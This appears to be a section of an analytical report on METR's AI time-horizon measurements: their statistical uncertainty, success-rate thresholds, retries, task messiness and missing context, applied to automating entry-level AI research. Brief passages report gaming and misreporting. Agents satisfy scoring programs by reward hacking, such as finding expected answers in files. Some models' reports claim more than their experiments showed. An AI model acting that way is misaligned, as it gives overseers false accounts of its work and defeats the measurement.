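The horizon of any particular model is far less certain than the trend. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

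That correction is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6's time horizon would be no longer than METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. At the upper end, Opus 4.6 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 66 hours, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

The interval is so wide because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Estimating the length at which success falls to one half requires many tasks shorter than that length and many longer. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

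With so few failures, the estimate depends heavily on how steeply the fitted curve falls. If an agent succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks, the logistic formula gives it a 50% horizon of 24 hours with a steepness b of 1, but 72 hours with a b of 0.5. A large suite of longer tasks would show which value is right. Without one, a small change in the analysis can move the horizon by days.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain as well, since METR estimated all but five of the 31 in TH1.1. An estimate of ten hours can easily be off by a factor of two. Such errors would partly cancel out in a suite with hundreds of long tasks, but they can shift the result in one with a few dozen.

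An agent may also satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, both automatically and by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change a score. Because only 19 tasks are longer than eight hours, deciding that an agent cheated on one of them can noticeably lower its horizon. The reviewers' decisions therefore affect the figures for the best models more than those for weaker ones.

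The problem worsened during 2026. The last model on the TH1.1 chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of additional information from Anthropic. This judgement is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence for the trend than a measured horizon.

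### The newest figures at 50% and 80%

TH2's longer tasks made it possible to measure longer horizons. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week comes from this update, though models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues' title for the update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The 80% horizon is harder to estimate precisely. METR's February figures for Opus 4.6 put its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The ratio between them is about 14, compared with the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. For this model at least, the gap was wider, although METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

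Part of the gap may come from the method. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the success rates on easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at anything. METR acknowledges this in its note on the method's limits and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

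For a model with a 50% horizon of forty hours, the old ratio of four to six would mean an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, and Opus 4.6's ratio would mean about 3 hours. Naam gives a much higher figure of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. He converted ECI scores into METR horizons to get this figure, which he criticises as unrealistic. These values span a factor of nine, so anyone who thinks an automated researcher has to succeed four times out of five is working with a much less precise estimate than the 50% one.

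### Do equal factors mean equal progress?

Setting a threshold in hours also assumes that doubling the task length represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, as it appears to on METR's chart. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against this. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. All the AI systems share the same curve, so a bend reflects something about the tasks rather than a quirk of one model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions, and the more elaborate one also gives every task its own difficulty and accounts for similar tasks tending to be hard or easy together.

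To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and both versions did better than the straight line on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these systems' revised horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. A system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon.

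The straight-line fit in *BRIDGE* (2026) does not contradict this. The line relates the difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of human time and accounts for 81% of the variation. But the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit well over so wide a range while missing a flat stretch in the middle. The good overall fit supports the trend across many years, but is only weak evidence about one particular step.

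Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved model were. The acceleration in METR's chart also appears in the ability scores, so the flat stretch is unlikely to have created it. But the close match also means that METR's published horizons may behave more like scores on a general ability test than like literal task lengths. They can rank models correctly and show how quickly AI is improving even if a "ten-minute" horizon does not mean success on half of all ten-minute tasks.

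They also found that, across repeated runs, agents succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks. The share would be about 60% if the runs were independent, as METR's basic model assumes. Running an agent six times on one task therefore yields much less information than running it once on each of six tasks, so METR cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

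The available data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the line that roughly holds for tasks of several hours. Difficulty could flatten out again, perhaps because month-long projects consist of week-long pieces, and an AI with a forty-hour horizon might then be close to a horizon of several months. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, in which case the next doubling could take far longer than the last.

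### Errors in the human times

The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people or from an estimate. In TH1.1, 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so their lengths are expert estimates. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and doubling times to include this uncertainty, accounting for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody had completed.

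The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. Allowing for random errors in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours.

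If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles. The line on the chart moves up, but its slope stays the same. Counting the failed attempts has a similar effect because it raises every horizon by 28 to 47%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only a fifth of one doubling.

An error has to affect short and long tasks differently to change the slope, and even then it has to be large. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 grew from 3.6 minutes to 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings. If METR had measured the short tasks correctly but recorded only half the true length of the long ones, the real growth would have been about seven and a half doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be only about 13% shorter.

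ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have made one error of this type by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. METR's time estimates for the long tasks would then be too short, and it would have underestimated both the newest horizons and how fast horizons are growing. The public data are not enough to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that are needed.

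### Consequences for a threshold in hours

The slope of the trend is thus better known than its level, and which matters more depends on the purpose. An error in the level changes a forecast's dates only a little. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts them by just over 4 months. METR argued in 2025 that even a tenfold error would shift a forecast by only about two years, and at the newer rate the shift would be one year.

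A company with a safety threshold must instead decide whether its current model is above or below that threshold. If the threshold were forty hours and METR measured a model's horizon at forty hours, plausible errors in the human times alone could mean that the model had passed the threshold months earlier or would not reach it for months. The company would also have to compare that horizon with the length of its own researchers' tasks. An error that affects all of METR's times equally does not change the trend, but it distorts this comparison unless the company measures its researchers' tasks in the same way.

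A horizon threshold would be more definite if it specified the task suite. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old suite, TH1, and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one, TH1.1, so it would have been below a three-hour threshold on the old suite and above it on the new one.

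## How reliable an automated researcher would have to be

A threshold in hours must specify a success rate as well as a task suite. GPT-5 would pass a two-hour threshold at a 50% success rate, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

The success rate an automated researcher needs depends on the task. A company can profit from an agent that fails half the time if it can spot the failures quickly, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time may still not be worth using if nobody notices its mistakes until they have ruined an expensive training run.

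### Why METR reports the 50% horizon first

METR reports the 50% horizon first because it can measure that point best. An agent produces many successes and failures on tasks near that horizon, and both help to locate the curve. At the 99% horizon, it fails only once in a hundred runs, which gives too few failures to estimate from, and those failures are hard to tell apart from faults in the tasks.

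METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in all. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If bugs made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support a confident figure even at 95%. Horizons at high success rates are therefore extrapolations that depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

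### Two curves through one point

On METR's logistic curve, the 80% and 99% horizons follow from the 50% horizon h50 and the steepness b:

h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/b)

h99 = h50 × (1/99)^(1/b)

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler rule. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

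p(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Solving Ord's formula for t gives t = h50 × log2(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. These ratios are the same for every agent, because the formula has no separate parameter for how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

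For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours, the logistic curve has b = ln 4 / ln(16/3.5), or about 0.91. Ord's curve uses only the 50% horizon.

| | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 95% horizon | 38 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 30% | 18% |

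The curves cross at 16 hours. The constant-failure curve predicts a higher success rate than the other for shorter tasks and a lower one for longer tasks. On either curve, a model that completes half of all two-day tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

### Which curve fits better

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in January with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to Ord's formula:

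p(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's constant failure rate. If k is below 1, the success rate falls faster at first and more slowly later. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones. In February Ord gave up the constant rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that success on tasks beyond the 50% horizon is better than the half-life formula predicts, and success on shorter tasks is worse.

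However, the data do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one, as each fitted better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. In March, METR tested a range of curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models did best, and the Weibull curve and METR's usual one did almost as well. In the example, this makes the 30% success rate on forty-hour tasks more believable than the 18%.

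These tests provide little evidence about very high success rates. A Weibull curve through the example's 50% and 80% horizons has a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes, half the logistic figure. The gap can be much wider when each curve is fitted to real results. Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he mainly concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

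### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve cannot show whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Hamilton and Ord both took a k below 1 to mean that they do, which would make it easier to delegate month-long projects.

Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its average success rate on 16-hour tasks is 45%. If all tasks had the same failure rate, that would imply 20% on 32-hour tasks, but the actual average is 36% because the agent still does well on the easy half. The success curve flattens even though the agent's failure rate never falls during a task.

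Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. In the main analysis of TH1.1, the results pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models, as one would expect if errors compound. But this did not hold up for any of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

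The analysis also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, calculate a chain of numbers, each depending on the one before. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, the model got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800. The longer input caused most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the early steps of longer chains.

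The assumption can therefore fail, and we cannot tell from METR's data whether agents' errors compound. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th number and had it do the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about what it was on the short task. This arithmetic is far simpler than research, but if the result carries over, dividing a long project into pieces could make an agent more reliable, provided that somebody can confirm each intermediate result.

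### The argument for 80% or more

Research tasks often feed into one another. If a project requires ten tasks in a row to succeed, an agent with a 50% success rate on each completes the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it completes 11% of projects, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. By this reasoning, even the 80% horizon requires too little reliability. Ord says much useful work requires 99% reliability, and METR thinks that when reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify, a task is worth automating only above 98%.

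The entry-level researcher threshold also seems to require more than 50% reliability. A company would not keep a junior researcher who failed half of their assignments, and "fully automate" means that nobody is left to redo the failed ones. If the threshold required 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a working week, the model in the example would be far below it, because its 80% horizon is less than half a working day.

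The calculation for the ten tasks assumes that nobody notices a failure until the project is over. In practice, people notice some failures earlier, and they don't meet a 99% standard on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. Ord observes that they still succeeded on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would give about 6%.

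Hamilton's fit gives humans a k of 0.37. If a person and an agent with a k of 0.6 had the same 50% horizon, the person would complete 20% of tasks ten times as long as that horizon, and the agent 6%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent would complete 84% and the person 74%. People would therefore keep an advantage on the long projects that make up much of research.

This comparison is weak evidence about researchers, though. Many of METR's contractors gave up because of how it paid them, and Ord points out that mixing people of different skill flattens the human curve. A contractor who gives up has obviously failed, whereas an agent may hand in a wrong result that looks finished. Human failures are a good reason not to demand a 99% success rate everywhere, but they don't show that an agent with the same success rate as a person would be equally useful.

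### How far retries help

If a program can check the result, a company can simply run the agent again. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 50%, four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success, and seven would have a 99% chance. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that repeated runs can share a prompt, stored data or the difficulty of the task, so they are not truly independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, which is a sign of this dependence.

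*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows how large the effect can be for recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its financial audit tasks on a single attempt:

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass in two attempts | 79% | 90% |
| At least one pass in eight attempts | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Eight passes in eight attempts | 44% | 5% |

With seven retries, the model passed a little more than half of the tasks it had initially failed, mostly on the first retry. It was also far more consistent than you would expect from its single-attempt success rate, since it succeeded on every attempt at 44% of the tasks.

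Auditing is not AI research, but GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks show the same pattern. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks of around two hours, so retries could raise its success rate on tasks of that length from about one half to at most about two thirds.

Whether such consistency is good depends on the purpose. A team that uses agents alongside people can learn which tasks a consistent agent always fails and stop assigning them. An agent that fails unpredictably is harder to plan around, but it could eventually complete every task with enough retries and a good way to check its work. It would therefore be closer to the entry-level researcher threshold than the consistent agent, which leaves some tasks that always need a person.

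### When 50% is enough

Suppose a task would take a researcher H hours. Setting up and running the agent costs the equivalent of *a* hours, and checking its result takes *c* hours. If the check is always right and the researcher does the task by hand after a failure, the expected cost is

a + c + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H whenever p is greater than (a + c)/H.

For an eight-hour task that takes half an hour to set up and half an hour to check, the agent saves time on average if its success rate is above 12.5%. At 50%, the expected human time is 5 hours, a saving of 3. But if somebody has to spend five hours checking the agent's analysis, the break-even rate rises to 69%. The expected time at a 50% success rate is then 9.5 hours, longer than doing the work by hand, and even at 80% the agent saves less than an hour.

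Retrying can be cheaper than falling back on the researcher. If attempts are independent, the expected cost is (a + c)/p, which is 2 hours for the agent with the half-hour check. Real attempts are only partly independent, so the true figure would lie between 2 and 5 hours if the company stops retrying at a sensible point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends including failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost of each success, because a price per attempt makes an unreliable agent look cheaper than it is.

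Checking a task in pieces and retrying only those that fail can take less work than retrying the whole task. On the example's logistic curve, an agent needs 3.3 attempts on average to complete a forty-hour task, the equivalent of 132 hours of human work. If the task divides into ten four-hour pieces, the agent has a 78% chance of completing each one, and the total falls to about 51 hours. This again assumes that attempts are independent, and somebody must be able to verify the intermediate results. That is possible for a data-processing program but usually not for the choice of a research direction, since months may pass before anyone knows whether it was right.

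These calculations show when an agent is worth using, but an agent must meet a higher standard to automate a job. If a researcher has to take over half of the tasks, the company still needs researchers. METR adds that halving the number of human interventions does not halve the human work, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix.

### When 95% is too low

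The calculation changes if a failure can go unnoticed. Suppose an agent prepares the data for a training run that costs $2 million in computing power, and a mistake in the data would make the run worthless. Doing the work by hand would take a researcher a week and cost $8,000 at $200 an hour. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and nobody can tell when it has failed, the company loses an average of $100,000 per run.

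Researchers also make mistakes, and if 2% of their datasets have a hidden fault, the average loss from doing the work by hand is $40,000. Using the agent saves $8,000 in labour but adds $60,000 in wasted runs. To break even, the agent could have a hidden failure rate only 0.4 percentage points higher than the researcher's, so it would need a success rate of 97.6%.

Checking the datasets can lower the required success rate again. Suppose that a small trial run exposes nine out of ten faulty datasets, whether the agent or the researcher prepared them, and that repairing a dataset costs little. Hidden failures then fall to 0.5% for the agent and 0.2% for the researcher. The agent now adds $6,000 in expected losses, slightly less than the labour it saves, so a 95% success rate is just enough.

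The figures are invented, but they show that the required success rate depends on how many errors the checker misses and how much damage those errors do, so two forty-hour tasks can need very different rates. A company could save money by using a second agent as the checker, but only if that agent doesn't overlook the same mistakes as the first.

### Do the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel?

If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, a fixed factor converts one into the other, so it matters less which one a threshold uses. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, a difference well within the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Under Ord's formula, if the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles in the same period.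 The logistic curve also gives the same doubling time at every success rate, provided that b stays the same from model to model.

The ratio has varied more for individual models. The 50% horizon was about 4 times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 times for GPT-5 and, even after METR's March 2026 correction, about 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If that widening were real, the 80% horizon would be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

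METR's comparison of curves suggests that much of the widening comes from the method. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

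If the fitted curves have the same steepness for all models, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about 5. The shared steepness forces this ratio to be the same for every model, so the ratio isn't evidence that the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel. But the curves with a shared steepness also predicted the left-out tasks better than curves with a separate steepness for each model, which is some evidence that the trends are parallel.

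If the 50% horizon is 5 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. That delay is 16 months at a doubling time of 7 months, and about 8 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A threshold of 40 hours at 80% is then equivalent to one of 200 hours at 50%. If the ratio were 10, the equivalent would be 400 hours, and the delay would be 12 months at the recent doubling time.

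A company that needs high reliability could therefore state its threshold as a longer 50% horizon, but this loses some of the advantage of measuring at 50%, because the test tasks would have to be longer. METR would need many tasks of about 200 hours to confirm a 200-hour horizon at 50%, but mostly tasks of around 40 hours to confirm a 40-hour horizon at 80%.

At 99%, the conversion is little better than a guess. On the example's logistic curve, the 99% horizon is 7.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, a delay of 26 months at the recent rate. Ord's comparison with the Weibull curve suggests the 99% horizon could be 20 times shorter than the logistic curve implies, which would add another 16 months.

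## How messy tasks and missing context change the figure

METR's horizons, at any success rate, come from test tasks that METR timed with people who were new to them. A researcher's real assignments are messier because the goal may be unclear, no program checks the answer, and other people are involved. They also depend on context, meaning what the researcher already knows about the code, the project and the team.

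Messiness and context need separate corrections. Messiness lowers an agent's chance of success on a task of a given length, while context changes how long the task counts as being. If a newcomer needs *c* times as long as an insider, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* newcomer hours has a horizon of *h*/*c* insider hours. If messiness instead divides the agent's odds of success by *k* at every length, its horizon on METR's logistic curve falls to

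h / k^(1/b)

where *b* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose an agent has a forty-hour horizon on tidy tasks but completes only 20% of messy forty-hour tasks. Its odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so *k* is 4, and with a *b* of 1 its horizon on messy tasks is 10 hours. If newcomers also take five times as long as insiders, those 10 hours are only 2 hours of an insider's time.

Multiplying the corrections for messiness and missing context can count the same difficulty twice. When nobody has written down where the data are or which settings the team uses, the task is messier for the agent and also takes a newcomer longer.

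### METR's sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues drew up a list of 16 factors that could make real work harder for AI than their own tasks of the same length:

| Aspect of the task | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | The instructions do not spell out how the result will be scored; a program alone cannot score it; the agent has no ready way to check its work; the solution must also work in cases that the instructions do not mention |
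| Surroundings | The environment changes during the work; the agent has to coordinate with others in real time; opponents can exploit weak moves |
| Mistakes and resources | Some resource is limited; some mistakes are irreversible; the agent cannot easily start again; it is hard to tell what a different choice would have led to |
| Demands on the agent | The situation is new; the agent has to seek out information; it has to improve its own skills; it has to modify itself |
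| Origin | The task comes from real work |

A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even a routine assignment for a junior researcher, such as finding out why a training run became unstable, would probably score about 6. The task comes from real work, computing time is limited, the researcher has to look for the relevant information, nobody has defined what counts as an explanation, no test confirms the answer, and it is hard to know what would have happened with other settings.

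After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Going from the average messiness score of 3.2 to the maximum of 8 would lower it by 39 percentage points. An agent that completes half of the tasks of average messiness at a given length would therefore complete 11% of the messiest tasks of that length. Its odds of success would be an eighth as high, so its horizon would be about 8 times shorter if *b* is 1 and 13 times shorter if *b* is 0.8.

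This could account for a discount of roughly tenfold, but the estimate is crude. The 8 points are an average over strong and weak models, and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. The straight line also cannot continue far beyond the data. At a messiness score of 10, it would put the same agent's success rate below zero, and a research paper could score well above 10. METR's tasks therefore provide no estimate of the discount for the messiest parts of research.

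Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. AI models succeeded less often on the messier half, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves from 2023 to early 2025, with no plateau on the messier one. This is the best direct evidence that messiness lowers the time horizon without changing its growth rate. However, the comparison covers only about two years, mostly before reasoning models, and even the messier half contains only tasks that a program can score.

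METR also examined failed runs qualitatively. A 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of 31 sampled failures. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. Agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes, but they still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

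Software projects let researchers measure one part of messiness, the difference between passing a test and doing acceptable work. A program can run the tests, but a maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, decides whether to accept a change. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

METR first made this comparison in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model of early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that did not meet the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that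 the original human work took.

The agent's success rate was zero by the standard of full automation. It could still save time as a tool, since 26 minutes of repairs is much less than 1.3 hours of work. The same results can therefore support claims that AI speeds up programming and that it cannot yet replace a programmer.

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used more solutions and newer models. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, which its makers filtered so that each is well specified and a program can check the solution. Maintainers reviewed solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one. The review included human solutions because maintainers are not perfectly consistent and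 reject some of those too. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

If half of an agent's successes are unacceptable, a 50% success rate becomes 25%. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, which shortens the horizon by a factor of three to four for a *b* between 0.8 and 1. The true discount could be smaller, because the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments. Junior programmers rarely get a change accepted without comments either.

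The acceptance rate rose between the older and newer models, but by about ten percentage points a year less than the test pass rate. METR regarded this finding as only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that comparing the two halves of METR's own suite can settle whether the discount grows, since both halves are scored automatically.

A reviewer of Kwa and colleagues' paper thinks the most important question about any month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a reliable way of telling whether the result is right. If it does, the reviewer expects that within five years models will succeed at it half the time. Much of a junior researcher's code has tests, but there is usually no test for a conclusion about why one training method works better than another.

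### Contractors, maintainers and new hires

METR tested the effect of context on its own codebase. It asked outside contractors to fix a small set of issues that its staff had already fixed, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that METR would rate at two hours, based on contractors' times, would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

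Kwa and colleagues also ran agents on these issues. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. That makes sense, because the agents had no more experience with the codebase than the contractors did. It also supports METR's practice of timing newcomers, as long as readers remember that the task lengths are newcomers' times.

Applying the result to a job requires the reverse conversion, multiplying an insider's time by the ratio. At the smallest measured ratio, 5, an insider's eight-hour task counts as forty hours, and an agent with a forty-hour horizon would complete it about half the time. At a ratio of 18, the same task counts as 144 hours, far beyond that agent's horizon.

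These ratios come from a handful of short issues and probably do not apply to long tasks. Part of a newcomer's time goes into setting up the software and finding the right files, which need not take longer when the task itself is longer. If that overhead is a fixed number of hours *f*, a task that takes an insider *m* hours takes a newcomer

t = m + f

If missing context adds an hour to every task, a fifteen-minute task takes 75 minutes, five times as long, but an eight-hour task takes only nine hours. The correction for context would then almost disappear as horizons grow.

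A newcomer to an AI laboratory may need weeks to learn which experiments colleagues have already tried, which results nobody trusts and why the code is written the way it is. If learning this takes 160 hours, a task that takes an insider eight hours takes a newcomer 168 hours, or 21 times as long. An agent that starts every task with no knowledge of the laboratory would therefore need a horizon of about a working month to complete that one-day task with a 50% success rate.

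METR chose a month, or 167 working hours, as the target for its 2025 forecast partly for this reason. New employees typically become productive after around a month, although onboarding can take from a few weeks to more than a year. An AI that could complete month-long tasks could acquire context as a new employee does, and then do work that depends on it. By this argument, the correction for missing context stops mattering about two doublings beyond the forty-hour horizons of November 2026.

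The argument assumes that the agent can find the context and keep it. Much of what colleagues know is in their heads or in old conversations, and an agent that starts each task with an empty memory has to learn everything again. A company can reduce this overhead by keeping written notes for its agents. The agents would then need a horizon shorter than a month.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take a newcomer fit an entry-level hire better than an experienced researcher, because someone in their first weeks at a company also lacks context, and supervisors are likely to give them tasks that need little of it. But "entry-level" describes experience in the field, and a junior researcher who has been on a team for six months knows its code as well as many senior colleagues. An agent that matched junior researchers only in their first month would not have automated their job, because companies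 hire them for what they can do after that month.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update went beyond time horizons and included research-related tasks with no simple test of success. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI systems, as METR's own staff do, and METR researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

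Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This bar must be lower than real usefulness, or the two results would contradict each other. A company that wanted to replace a person who designs evaluations would need a model that meets the higher standard.

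In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that it had already used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The existing ratings let METR compare a model's judgement with them. Researchers also judge arguments, for example when they decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but a model could be poor at philosophy and good at judging experiments.

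Earlier evaluations found the same weakness in research tasks. In METR's June tests, Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model had solved there before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

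The pattern also appears in how companies use agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress is easy to verify, such as making a program run faster or reproducing another program's behaviour. Agents did significantly worse when a problem required strategic judgement.

None of these results yields a discount factor. Kinniment and colleagues' design task may well take a person a few days, but a model that produces no useful design has no success rate from which to calculate a horizon. Models might not do better on a shorter version either, because the hard part of a task can already be short. An evaluation designer may spend two weeks building a test and only ten minutes choosing what to measure, and the agent can get that choice wrong.

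### Inventing a method and answering an open question

An agent can fail at research even when a program can score the result. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models must invent something instead of carrying out a plan. Epoch AI took a training method that people had recently developed and asked models that had never seen it to find one as good. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI compared their results with the human method's improvement over the same starting point.

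GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, achieved 15% of that improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In their reports, both models claimed more than their experiments had shown. Two newer models did better, though not as well as the people. However, they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about models' ability to invent. Owen answers no to the question in the title, based on "early evidence".

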